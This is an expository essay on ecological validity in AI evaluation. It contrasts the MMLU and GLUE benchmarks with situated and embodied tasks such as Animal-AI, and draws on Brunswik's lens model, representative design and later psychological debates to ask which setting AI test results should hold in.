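# Ecological validity in AI evaluation: situated and embodied tasks compared with MMLU and GLUE

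## What MMLU and GLUE measure

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's results hold in the natural setting of interest. As a measure of how people drive, a test on public roads has more of it than a written quiz about road signs. The idea comes from psychology. It matters in artificial intelligence because much of the evidence about language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more) comes from written quizzes. Two of the best known are GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, 2018) and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020). Critics argue that tasks requiring perception, use of context and adaptive action reveal strengths and gaps that these tests miss.

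*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes a sample MMLU question for each subject. The conceptual physics question describes a model aeroplane that flies slower against the wind and faster with the wind behind it. It asks whether, when the aeroplane is launched at right angles to the wind, its ground speed compared with flight in still air is (A) the same, (B) greater, (C) less, or (D) greater or less depending on the wind. The answer is B, because the aeroplane's own velocity *v* is perpendicular to the wind's velocity *w*, which makes the ground speed √(*v*² + *w*²), and this is greater than *v*. A system gets the same mark whether it adds the vectors, recalls a textbook or guesses correctly.

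Animal-AI, by contrast, poses physical problems in a simulated 3D laboratory, using tests borrowed from research on animal cognition. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of a ball-shaped agent in a walled arena. In some tasks, a rewarding sphere sits out of reach on a pillar, and the agent has to push a block to knock the sphere down. The instructions describe the kinds of object that may appear, including pushable blocks, but the model has to work out which ones matter in the task. The model receives a picture of the arena and a health reading, and replies with a short script, such as turning 30 degrees or going forward ten steps. The simulator runs the script and returns a new picture. Momentum carries the agent slightly further than the command specifies, and if the agent makes a half-turn in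 a single command, the model doesn't see what was to the side. The agent's reward shrinks as time passes.

MMLU and GLUE are *static benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with stored answers. The system answers each question once, and its answers do not affect what comes next. The pillar problem is a *situated task*, one set in a particular physical or digital environment whose details the system must find out and use. Fixing a fault on an unfamiliar computer is another example. The pillar problem is also an *embodied task* because the model controls a body, in this case a simulated one, through sensors and movements. Each action changes what the model observes next. This arrangement is called a *closed loop*. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or time-out.

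The *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. In Animal-AI, it puts pictures and health readings into prompts, keeps a record of earlier moves, and translates each script into the frame-by-frame inputs that the simulator needs. Static benchmarks have simpler harnesses, which consist of a prompt template and a rule for extracting the answer.

### GLUE: nine judgements about short texts

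*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English data sets that researchers already considered challenging. For each, the system receives a sentence or a pair of sentences and must return a label or, in one case, a number.

| Task | What the system decides | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 |
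| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | 5,400 |
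| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow if this name replaces the pronoun? | 634 | 146 |

The last four GLUE tasks are inference tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) includes an example from one of them, RTE. The text is a news report that lung cancer has killed Dana Reeve, aged 44, whose late husband was the actor Christopher Reeve. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." This is true, since a fall from a horse paralysed him in 1995, but it doesn't follow from the text, so the correct answer is that there is no entailment. A system that answered from its knowledge of the world would get the item wrong.

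Most tasks use accuracy, the share of correct answers. Some add or substitute a measure that copes better with lopsided data, such as F1, which combines how many of the system's "yes" answers are right with how many of the true "yes" cases it finds. Where a task has two measures, the GLUE website averages them first. It then takes the plain mean of the nine task scores. For the best system at launch, in the order of the table, that gives

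(33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.7 + 73.25 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1) / 9 = 70.0.

The 65.1 at the end is the WNLI score a system gets by always choosing the more common answer. No model did better, so the GLUE team entered that figure for all of them. An unweighted average also gives WNLI's 146 test items the same weight as Quora's 391,000, which mattered a good deal once people began comparing models with humans.

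GLUE's human baseline comes from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They hired crowdworkers, gave them 20 practice examples per task and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The workers scored 87.1, and the best model on 24 May 2019 scored 83.9. By early July the best model scored 88.4, according to Wang and colleagues' SuperGLUE paper. Models therefore passed the human baseline within about six weeks of the May result, a little over a year after GLUE appeared.

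In May the workers led the best model by 3.2 points overall. This lead came entirely from WNLI, where they were 30.8 points ahead, which added 3.4 points to their lead in the nine-task average. On the other eight tasks taken together, the model had already drawn level. The human baseline was also modest. On the Quora task the models beat the workers by more than 12 points of F1, which Nangia and Bowman attribute largely to training, because the models had learned the data set's labelling habits from 364,000 examples and the workers from 20. "Above human level" on GLUE therefore means above a majority vote of briefly trained crowdworkers. Models reached much the same point on *SuperGLUE*, a successor with eight harder tasks, about a year after its release, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) calls its human baselines unreliable as well.

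Wang and colleagues designed GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) to favour models that carry linguistic knowledge from one task to another over programs built for a single task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects that the framing of GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE suggests something broader, that success on their particular tasks is progress towards a full solution to language understanding. Some of GLUE's nine tasks resemble real work, such as finding duplicate questions on a site like Quora. The inference tasks are further from what people ordinarily do, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory is given pairs of sentences and asked whether one entails the other. Wang and colleagues themselves call inference "a task with no natural input distribution" in a passage on GLUE's supplementary diagnostic items.

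### MMLU: 57 subjects and four options

Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU because they thought GLUE and similar benchmarks "evaluate linguistic skills more than overall language understanding" and did not test most of what a model learns from its training text. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination, university course questions, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 for each of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

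In the original procedure the prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, poses the question and ends with "Answer:". The harness then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its choice. Blind guessing earns 25%, so raw scores flatter weak systems. If a system knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, scored 43.9%. On this simple picture it knew about a quarter of the answers. (Real test-takers also rule out bad options, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

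Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that high accuracy on MMLU would require "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", and they hoped the test would be a lasting target. They acknowledged that a text-only test leaves out many important concepts conveyed through images, sound and physical interaction.

GLUE mostly tests how well a system understands the text it is given, while MMLU also tests what the system already knows, although the two are often mentioned together as tests of language understanding. Each item in RTE, one of GLUE's tasks, supplies the text on which the answer depends. MMLU's anatomy sample asks for the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, which a system that has never learned it can't work out by reading the question carefully. SuperGLUE, which kept GLUE's aims, excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge, such as those based on medical notes, while MMLU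 deliberately included subjects that people must study. GLUE does require some background knowledge, since its WNLI task relies on common sense, but it requires hardly any stored facts.

MMLU tests calculation as well as memory. One high school mathematics item describes three lights that start together and blink every two, three and five seconds respectively, and asks how many times all three blink together in seven minutes. They coincide every 30 seconds, which makes 14 times in 420 seconds plus the one at the start, so the answer is 15. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were scientific or technical ones heavy in mathematics. It could complete a sentence stating the order of arithmetical operations, but then wrongly gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

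MMLU still tests mostly recall. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, call it "mostly knowledge-driven". As evidence, they report that most of the models they considered scored higher on MMLU when they answered at once than when they reasoned step by step first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, step-by-step reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19%.

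Tests with different content can still rank models similarly. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests, several of them MMLU subjects. Scores on specialised knowledge correlated closely enough with scores on reading and writing to form a single statistical factor. Models that scored higher on knowledge also tended to score higher on reading, even though the tests are meant to measure different capacities.

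### From benchmark to legacy

MMLU has two human baselines. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. GPT-3 had already beaten that score when the paper came out, as had UnifiedQA, a smaller question-answering model that scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find them (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) and "an educated guess" where they could not.

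Scores rose quickly towards the estimated expert level of 89.8%, then slowly. The results table that Hendrycks and colleagues keep with the test's code lists Gopher (2021) at 60.0% and Chinchilla (2022) at 67.5%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. More than a year later, GPT-4o scored only one point higher, at 87.4%, and most of its rivals scored between 86% and 87%. Faulty questions were part of the problem. Experts who reviewed the MMLU items selected for MMLU-Pro found 350 wrong stored answers and 385 questions with other defects, such as depending on a missing image. Because of these errors, and because the expert level is partly guesswork, a score within a point or two of 89.8% is weak evidence of whether a model has matched the experts.

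MMLU-Pro gave the leading models room to improve for a while. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it, nine points ahead of the earlier GPT-4-Turbo, compared with a one-point lead on MMLU. That room has since disappeared. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes the original MMLU as too easy for the leading models. By late October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed even MMLU-Pro under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which does not mention GLUE. Six of the nine tests in the firm's main index, with 70% of the weight, now let the model use tools. The rest still include static questions, and the firm runs a small multilingual version of MMLU separately.

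### What static benchmarks are good for

MMLU and GLUE became standard for practical reasons, and any replacement has to compete with them on the same terms. The most obvious reason is cost. An MMLU answer is one letter, whereas an episode in Animal-AI may take dozens of exchanges, each including a picture and the whole history so far. Mecattaf and colleagues had to cap each episode at 30 scripts to stay within their budget. They tested 40 tasks, compared with about 14,000 questions in MMLU.

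Static tests are also easy to repeat and compare. Every model answers the same items, so researchers can compare a score from 2020 with one from 2024, or compare 591 models in a single analysis. GLUE also kept the test labels private for some of its tasks and limited submissions to two a day, to prevent people from tuning a system to the answers by trial and error.

A repeatable benchmark can still give imprecise scores. Wang and colleagues saw MMLU scores shift by 4 to 5% across 24 prompt styles, more than the gap between most leading models in 2024. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a study of 11 models in which reordering the answer options could change the results. A fixed, public set of questions also makes shortcuts and contamination (test items appearing in training data) more likely. How well the scores predict performance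 elsewhere is a separate question. Results on situated tests vary too. Mecattaf and colleagues used the least random setting for their models, still got varying replies, and ran every task three times.

Finally, tests with stored answers can be scored without a judge. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form writing is hard to grade and had no standard measure, and the SuperGLUE team rejected some text-generation tasks for the same reason. Several of the tests that Artificial Analysis now uses rely on another language model to apply a marking scheme or decide whether two answers match, and that model can also make mistakes.

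## What ecological validity means in psychology

Inexpensive, repeatable scores are useful only if people can infer something from them about performance outside the test. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because much of what they know about perception and memory comes from laboratories. Their term "ecological validity" has had two meanings, the older of which does not concern tests.

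### Cues and the lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s to describe *cues*, the pieces of evidence that a person can perceive directly. In his sense, a cue's ecological validity is its correlation with a hidden property across the situations in which people meet them. For example, a shopper can't see how ripe a banana is inside, but can see the colour of its skin. If yellowness correlates 0.8 with ripeness among the bananas in a market, colour has high ecological validity as a cue to ripeness there. Stickers have none if ripe and unripe bananas carry them equally often. Ecological validity depends on the market rather than the shopper's eyesight, so colour would not help anyone judge ripeness in a shop that sold only yellow bananas.

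Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports how strongly some visual cues correlated with distance. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student, worked out the distances of things in magazine photographs and compared them with features of the pictures. A point's height in the picture correlated about 0.6 with its distance. The number of objects between two points correlated about 0.4 with their difference in depth, and brightness correlated about 0.2 with distance. Each figure rested on only 75 cases from 12 pictures, and Brunswik expected the figures to need considerable revision.

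Since every cue is fallible, people do better by combining several. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the world and the judgement. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates this with a tourist guessing the heights of skyscrapers in Manhattan. The tourist can count floors, compare a tower with its neighbours and recall the height of a familiar building at home. On one side of the lens, each cue correlates to some degree with the true height, and that correlation is the cue's ecological validity in Brunswik's sense. On the other side, the tourist gives each cue some weight in the guess, which Brunswik called *cue utilisation*. The correlation between the guesses and the true heights is the tourist's *achievement*.

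Later researchers turned the lens model into an equation. They fit one linear formula that predicts the true values from the cues, and another that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. Achievement is then

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

where

- *r*ₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judgements and the true values;
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the true values and what the first formula predicts for them;
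- *R*ₛ is the person's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and what the second formula predicts for them;
- *G* is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions;
- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas, which is positive when the person uses valid information that the formulas leave out.

In the invented market, where colour and stickers are unrelated to each other, the cues predict ripeness with *R*ₑ = 0.8. One shopper's ratings depend entirely on these two cues, correlating 0.6 with colour and 0.8 with stickers. This shopper is perfectly consistent (*R*ₛ = 1) but relies too much on stickers, so *G* is only 0.6 and achievement is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48. A less consistent shopper who looks only at colour, with *R*ₛ = 0.9 and *G* = 1, reaches 0.72. If this shopper also squeezes the fruit, raising *C* to 0.5, achievement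 rises to about 0.85.

The equation helps explain why a judge does badly. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived (−0.001). The slides may have contained little information about survival (low *R*ₑ), or the pathologists may have relied on the wrong features (low *G*) or rated similar slides differently (low *R*ₛ). Only the last two would be shortcomings of the pathologists. *C* usually matters little, averaging 0.08 in earlier research.

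The equation gives each person one fixed set of weights, but people switch between cues as circumstances change. If another building hides the lower floors of a skyscraper, the tourist can use the usual height of towers in that district instead. Brunswik considered this kind of substitution fundamental to behaviour, and Scholten and colleagues argue that the equation can't show when or how it happens.

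### Sampling situations as well as people

*Representative design*, a separate idea of Brunswik's, is the rule that researchers who want to draw conclusions about an environment should sample experimental situations from it, much as pollsters sample voters. Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who spent decades developing Brunswik's work, says in *Representative Design* (1998) that results generalise only to the people and circumstances sampled. Psychologists accepted this for people but ignored it for everything else, which Hammond calls a "double standard".

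Brunswik collected examples from research on whether people can judge character or intelligence by appearance, in which many judges assessed only a few people. One study had 323 judges but showed them films of only 15 students. The most extreme case was a newspaper report of a crowd that failed to tell a railway president from a criminal when both sat on a stage. A psychologist cited the report as proof that such judgements are futile in general, but the crowd had judged only two people, and a different pair might have given the opposite result.

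However many situations an experiment includes, they need to preserve the natural correlations between cues. Natural cues tend to go together, and people learn to use that. In a standard experiment, researchers vary one factor while holding the others constant, or cross all the factors so that none is correlated with any other. If an experimenter painted bananas so that every colour appeared equally often at every stage of ripeness, the validity of colour as a cue to ripeness would fall to zero. Shoppers who judge by colour would then do no better than chance, and their scores would be a poor guide to how they do at the market.

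Critics asked how anyone could sample situations, since nobody has a list of all the mazes a rat might run. Hammond answers that researchers first need a theory of which features of the environment matter, just as pollsters decide that age and sex matter. For Brunswik, the feature that mattered was uncertainty. The mazes of the 1930s always rewarded one turn and never the other, whereas an animal's natural surroundings are rarely so dependable. In 1939 Brunswik published an experiment with rats in a maze where both sides held food some of the time. The rats learned to prefer the better side when the chances of food were 75% and 25%, but not when they were 67% and 33%.

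Brunswik's fullest demonstration, published in 1944, concerned *size constancy*, our ability to see an object as the same size whether it is near or far. An assistant interrupted a university student at random moments in her daily routine. Each time, the student estimated the size and distance of whatever she was looking at, and how large it appeared in her field of view. The assistant then measured the real sizes and distances. Of the 174 situations recorded, Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the length she judged lay at right angles to her line of sight.

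Her estimates correlated about 0.99 with the true sizes (both on a logarithmic scale). She can't have relied only on the size of the image in her eye. Among the 59 objects larger than 10 centimetres, image size correlated just 0.14 with real size, yet her estimates correlated 0.95 with it. The figure of 0.99 slightly overstates her accuracy, because the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Over such a range, a correlation can stay close to 1 even when some estimates are wrong by a factor of three or four, as a few of hers were.

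Brunswik used the same data to check a textbook illusion, in which people overestimate vertical lines compared with horizontal ones. Laboratory drawings produce it reliably. The 25 vertical lengths from the student's day showed no sign of it when compared with the 57 horizontal ones, and if anything the trend ran slightly the other way. That is too few cases to settle the matter, but it shows how sampling everyday situations can test whether a laboratory effect also occurs outside the laboratory.

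The study also covers many situations but only two people, the student and the assistant, which is the reverse of the usual weakness. The assistant's estimates were about as accurate as the student's. Brunswik acknowledged that the work took an "almost inordinate" amount of time.

### How the meaning shifted

Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" to describe experiments and tests. Hammond didn't know who started this usage and could only date it to about 25 years before 1998. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne, who adapted the term to mean the generalisation of findings beyond the laboratory.

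*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes two influential versions of the concept that followed in the 1970s. Ulric Neisser, a cognitive psychologist, used the term in 1976 to warn that an artificial experiment may differ from everyday life in ways that make its results irrelevant. In 1977, Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied child development, instead asked whether participants experience the environment as having the properties the researcher assumes it has. By that standard, a laboratory playroom is a good place to study how toddlers react to strange surroundings but a poor place to study how they behave at home, because the strangeness makes them more anxious and less sociable.

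Neisser's version became the better known, particularly after he told a conference in 1978 that memory researchers had neglected nearly everything interesting about memory. Psychologists then argued through the 1990s over whether realistic experiments are worth their loss of control. By then, textbooks were defining ecological validity as the principle that research must resemble real life so that its results will generalise to it. This definition conflates resemblance with generalisation, although a study can have either without the other.

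### Whether the modern sense is confused or empty

Hammond calls the modern usage a corruption because it involves applying a precise term for the relation between a cue and a property to the separate problem that representative design was meant to solve. Hammond found it ironic that psychologists who had dismissed representative design were demanding something like it under the wrong name, without the sampling that would justify their conclusions.

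The other complaint is that the modern sense has no definite content. In a companion essay that Holleman and colleagues quote, Hammond writes that there is "no such thing as a 'real-world'", since nobody has said what properties it has. Holleman and colleagues found researchers attributing ecological validity to at least eleven kinds of thing, including stimuli, theories and data, usually without saying how they judged it. They trace the problem to 1899, when the psychologist Wesley Mills objected that cats couldn't behave naturally in the small boxes Edward Thorndike made them escape from. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without saying what in particular was wrong with them.

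Judgements of complexity are no more reliable. Vision scientists often use a blurred, striped disc called a Gabor patch, which they consider simple because a short formula describes it exactly. Someone who has never seen one may find a photograph of zebras easier to understand. Holleman and colleagues would prefer researchers to name the situation they are studying. One team measured how often people looked at each other while baking a cake together, and regretted that it couldn't generalise about the amount of eye contact in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues think the team learned something about attention during cake-baking, and that there is no single category of real-world interaction to generalise to.

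Defenders of the modern sense have replied in two ways. The entry on ecological validity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts that researchers often use the term as "a checkbox" for their own work or "a cudgel" against other people's. But it points out that the meanings of scientific terms change, and that arguments about ecological validity have often helped researchers see the strengths and limits of their methods. Kihlstrom argues that the two senses are connected, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. The painted bananas show how this could work. Painting them destroys the validity of colour as a cue, so the results won't hold at the market. But an experiment's validity depends on more than its cues, since Bronfenbrenner's anxious toddlers might have every cue they need and still behave differently.

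The complaint about corruption is mainly about words, and it matters less now that almost everyone uses the newer sense. The complaint about emptiness is more serious, but researchers can answer it by doing what Holleman and colleagues ask. For example, instead of calling a test "ecologically valid", which is too vague to check, they can claim that patients' scores on it match how often those patients forget to take their medicine at home, which a clinic can check.

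### Neighbouring kinds of validity

Several other kinds of validity overlap with the modern sense of ecological validity. Suppose, for example, that a memory clinic reads patients a list of words, asks them to repeat it half an hour later, and uses the score to decide who needs help at home.

The test has *face validity* if it looks to patients and staff like a sensible test of memory. It has *construct validity* if the score reflects the capacity it is meant to measure (the *construct*, here memory) and not something else, such as hearing. It has *predictive validity* if the score predicts any later or separate outcome. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds with other people, materials and settings. Ecological validity in the modern sense concerns one kind of setting, the naturally occurring one that the clinic cares about, which here is the patients' homes.

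External and ecological validity are so close that Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004), in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, doubt whether psychologists needed the second term. The difference is clearest when a finding holds across laboratories. If ten clinics obtain the same results with ten different word lists, that is good evidence of external validity, but it doesn't show what happens in the patients' homes. A test can also have predictive validity without ecological validity, because scores on one word list may predict only scores on another.

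A test can have ecological validity without construct validity, or the reverse. If staff read the words in a memory test quietly, patients with poor hearing will score badly. The same patients may miss spoken reminders at home, so the test could predict missed appointments quite well while measuring memory poorly. The clinic would then know who needs help but might offer the wrong kind. A test can also measure memory well but predict little, because some forgetful people manage well with a diary.

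### Resemblance and prediction

Kvavilashvili and Ellis split ecological validity into *representativeness* (how closely a study matches the everyday form and context of what it investigates) and *generalisability* (whether its findings hold in everyday life). A study can be high or low on each independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Says little about the everyday outcome | Carries over to everyday life |
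|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | Professionals read real prisoners' files to forecast violence | A student judges the sizes of things she meets during her day |
| Looks artificial | Military recruits line up rods to show how well they judge depth | Volunteers learn nonsense syllables in short or long sessions |

In a study that Kaufmann and colleagues list, nine psychologists and nine case managers forecast violence by reading the files of 33 prisoners. The task was realistic, but the forecasts were not accurate. They had a correlation of −0.01 with what the prisoners did in their first six months in prison, though with only 33 prisoners, the true correlation could be somewhat higher.

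Findings from an artificial task can still hold in daily life. In 1897 the psychologist Adolf Jost had people repeat lists of nonsense syllables 24 times. Those who spread the repetitions over 12 days later recalled three times as much as those who crammed them into three days. Hardly anything in daily life resembles learning nonsense syllables, yet Kvavilashvili and Ellis recount that later researchers found the same advantage for spaced practice in children learning spelling and multiplication, students at statistics lectures, and postal workers learning to type postcodes. They conclude that Jost's experiment was ecologically valid, although it took decades of further research to show it. The research extended a general principle about practice, but no one had shown that a person who was good at nonsense syllables would also be good at postcodes.

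Artificial tests don't always predict real performance well. During the Second World War, recruits to the American forces had to line up two or three rods at the same distance, with almost no depth cues except the difference between the two eyes' views. According to Brunswik, the results bore no appreciable relation to how well flyers judged depth when landing an aeroplane. Pilots have many other cues when landing, so the test measured a real ability that contributed little to the task. Brunswik thought tests should be closer to life than this one, but he also held that statistical evidence matters more than likeness to life, and that it may sometimes favour "a seemingly unrelated test".

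Neuropsychologists assess people with brain injuries and diseases, and their tests help decide whether someone can live alone or go back to work. They have mostly defined ecological validity as the degree to which clinical tests "predict functional impairment", a phrase Holleman and colleagues quote. Many worry that the standard tests are too abstract to capture problems with cooking or shopping. Some have therefore built tests from everyday tasks, including a set of shopping errands, or put patients in virtual reality. Others have kept the existing tests and compared the scores with patients' behaviour and their own reports of daily life. The field calls a test's likeness to everyday tasks *verisimilitude* and its demonstrated relation to everyday functioning *veridicality*.

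Even when a test resembles daily life, a clinic needs to check whether it predicts how patients manage at home. Suppose 100 patients take the word-list test and also shop for ten items in a mock supermarket, where a member of staff reminds them whenever they stop. For the next month, their families count the errands they forget. Suppose also that word-list scores correlate 0.5 with remembering errands, and supermarket scores only 0.1. The word list is then the better guide, although the supermarket looks far more like daily life. The reminders remove what these patients find difficult, which is remembering to act without a prompt. With different patients, or without the reminders, the result might be reversed.

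From here on, *ecological validity* means how well test results hold in a named, naturally occurring setting. I refer to the older sense as Brunswik's. *Resemblance* means how similar the test is to that setting in what people perceive, what they have to do and where they do it. Resemblance is a reason to expect that results will carry over, but evidence that they do comes from comparing performance on the test with performance in the setting.

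Such a comparison can support two claims, which Brunswik also separated. A test may rank people correctly, so that those with higher scores forget fewer errands, without showing how many errands anyone will forget. Predicting that number requires test situations representative of the ones people will face. A clinic may need only the ranking to choose which patients to help first, but it needs the number to decide whether a particular patient can safely live alone.

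## Which environment counts when an AI system is tested

Anyone who calls a test of a language model ecologically valid has to say where the results are supposed to hold. For a memory clinic's tests, that setting is the patients' lives at home. A language model has no single setting, because the same model may answer a student's chemistry questions, sort a company's invoices and steer a robot. The relevant setting could be the human world, the text the model learned from, or the *deployment setting*, which consists of the users, inputs, tools, constraints and stakes involved in a system's actual use.

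### The human world, the training text and the deployment setting

Many of the capacities that researchers want to measure, such as physical common sense or a grasp of other people's intentions, are used every day, so there is reason to test AI systems on everyday human situations. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend this to researchers who want to know whether a system judges and behaves as people do. Their ideal tasks include ambiguity and missing information and draw on several abilities at once. But they warn that what is ecologically valid for a person may not be for an AI system, and they consider it unsettled how to establish ecological validity for both.

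The Sally-Anne test shows how a person's environment can differ from a model's. A child watches one doll hide a marble and another doll move it while the first is away, then says where the first doll will look for it. Children often encounter mistaken beliefs as they grow up, but a language model has probably read the test along with the expected answer, so the same scene may test understanding in a child and memory in a model. Animal-AI has a different mismatch, because a model can turn its agent round without seeing what it passes, while a person who turns round sees the room go by.

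Representative design samples from the environment to which the conclusions apply, which may not be the training text where the model learned its cues. The training text can still help explain a score, particularly when a test breaks a correlation that the model relies on. Brunswik's approach suggests that a model's habits should suit the correlations in that text, much as a shopper's habits suit the market where the shopper learned to buy fruit. If the shopper has moved to another town, however, the relevant environment is the new market. If the training text were the relevant environment for a model, MMLU would be among the most natural tests available, since its questions came from free online sources, and a good score would mainly show how the model handles more text from the internet.

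The right test environment depends on the claim being made. The deployment setting is most suitable when the claim is about usefulness. For example, a claim that a model helps blind people identify objects needs evidence from blind people. A general-purpose model has thousands of deployment settings, and no test could be ecologically valid for all of them, which is a good reason to name one. A harder problem is that the setting may not exist yet when the developer needs the test. Other claims need a different environment. A psychologist who asks whether a model reasons about beliefs as people do needs a sample of the situations in which people reason, whether or not anyone ever sells the model.

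### Starting from the user

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, made the deployment setting their standard for programs that people operate in ordinary language, such as voice assistants. Their ideal procedure has four steps:

1. Find a group of people who would benefit from using language to do a particular task, and for whom it would work better than the alternatives, such as menus or a query language.
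2. Collect conversations in a "Wizard of Oz" simulation, in which a hidden person plays the machine, interprets each request and enters the commands that carry it out.
3. Train a model on the recorded conversations and commands.
4. Have people from the same group use the model, and measure how satisfied they are compared with a traditional interface or a competing model.

A human wizard stands in for the system because nobody can record people using a system before it exists. Ideally, users believe they are dealing with a machine, because people adjust their language to the listener. De Vries and colleagues doubted that users in 2020 would believe this, given how long a human wizard takes to reply, and did not require it. The third step matters less now that developers can often start from a general-purpose model, but the other steps apply as much as before.

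Most of the recent benchmarks they considered departed from this ideal, in five common ways. Some used *synthetic language*. BabyAI, which trains agents to follow instructions, generates commands such as "open the yellow door, then go to the key behind you" from a grammar with a few dozen words. Larger grammars soon produce sentences that nobody would say, such as a question in the CFQ data set that asks whether a man's sibling married one person and influenced three members of a film's crew and another director.

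Others set an *artificial task*. In GuessWhat, the user asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in a picture the other player has in mind. The conversations are varied and natural enough, but nobody needs an interface for this outside the game. De Vries and colleagues accept that such games are useful for trying out new ideas, but they object to years of small improvements on them, which may never lead to a real application.

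A third departure is the *absence of prospective users*. For Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases. They were told to cover a range of query patterns and didn't want to know the answers. One of them asked for customers who "bought product 'food' at least once", which reads like a translation of the query.

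Scripts and priming can distort even a realistic task. MultiWOZ is a set of dialogues in which users followed written prompts to book hotels, restaurants and trains. One prompt described a restaurant that should serve Chinese food and be in the south, and the user typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". Someone looking for dinner would be more likely to type "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also have users finish each booking before starting the next, so no user changes restaurant after seeing the train times.

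Finally, some benchmarks use questions from real users but have *single-turn interfaces*. Google's Natural Questions comes from search engine logs, and each question stands alone. In conversation, people rely on what was said earlier. De Vries and colleagues quote a 1983 simulation of a sales assistant in which a customer asked for the largest disk under $40,000, heard the answer, and then asked, "The largest under $50 000?" In a later study of people querying a database, 36% of the questions depended on context.

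Benchmarks with several turns often only partly test how a system handles the consequences of its own replies. A common method gives the system a correct conversation up to some point and scores its next reply. In real use, a system that misunderstands a request then has to deal with a user who is trying to correct it. The recorded conversations don't include that situation unless the person playing the system (the "wizard") made the same mistake, so only a test in which a live user responds to the system can show whether it recovers.

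### Photographs taken by blind people

Most of these criticisms are based on reading the benchmarks' questions rather than comparing results. Visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture, allows such a comparison. The 2015 VQA data set contains more than 750,000 questions, and its creators said it mirrored real-world uses such as helping visually impaired people. They took the pictures from an existing collection of detailed scenes and had sighted crowd workers write the questions. They described to the workers a smart robot that could recognise objects, places and facial expressions, and asked them to "stump this smart robot" with a question any human could easily answer by looking at the picture.

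The VizWiz project (2018) collected questions from blind people, who photographed what was in front of them with their phones and asked what they needed to know. According to de Vries and colleagues, the questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete. They nearly always began with "what", rather than with phrases such as "how many" or "is it" that narrow the possible answers. Answering 21% of them required reading text in the picture. Many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor or did not show what the person was asking about.

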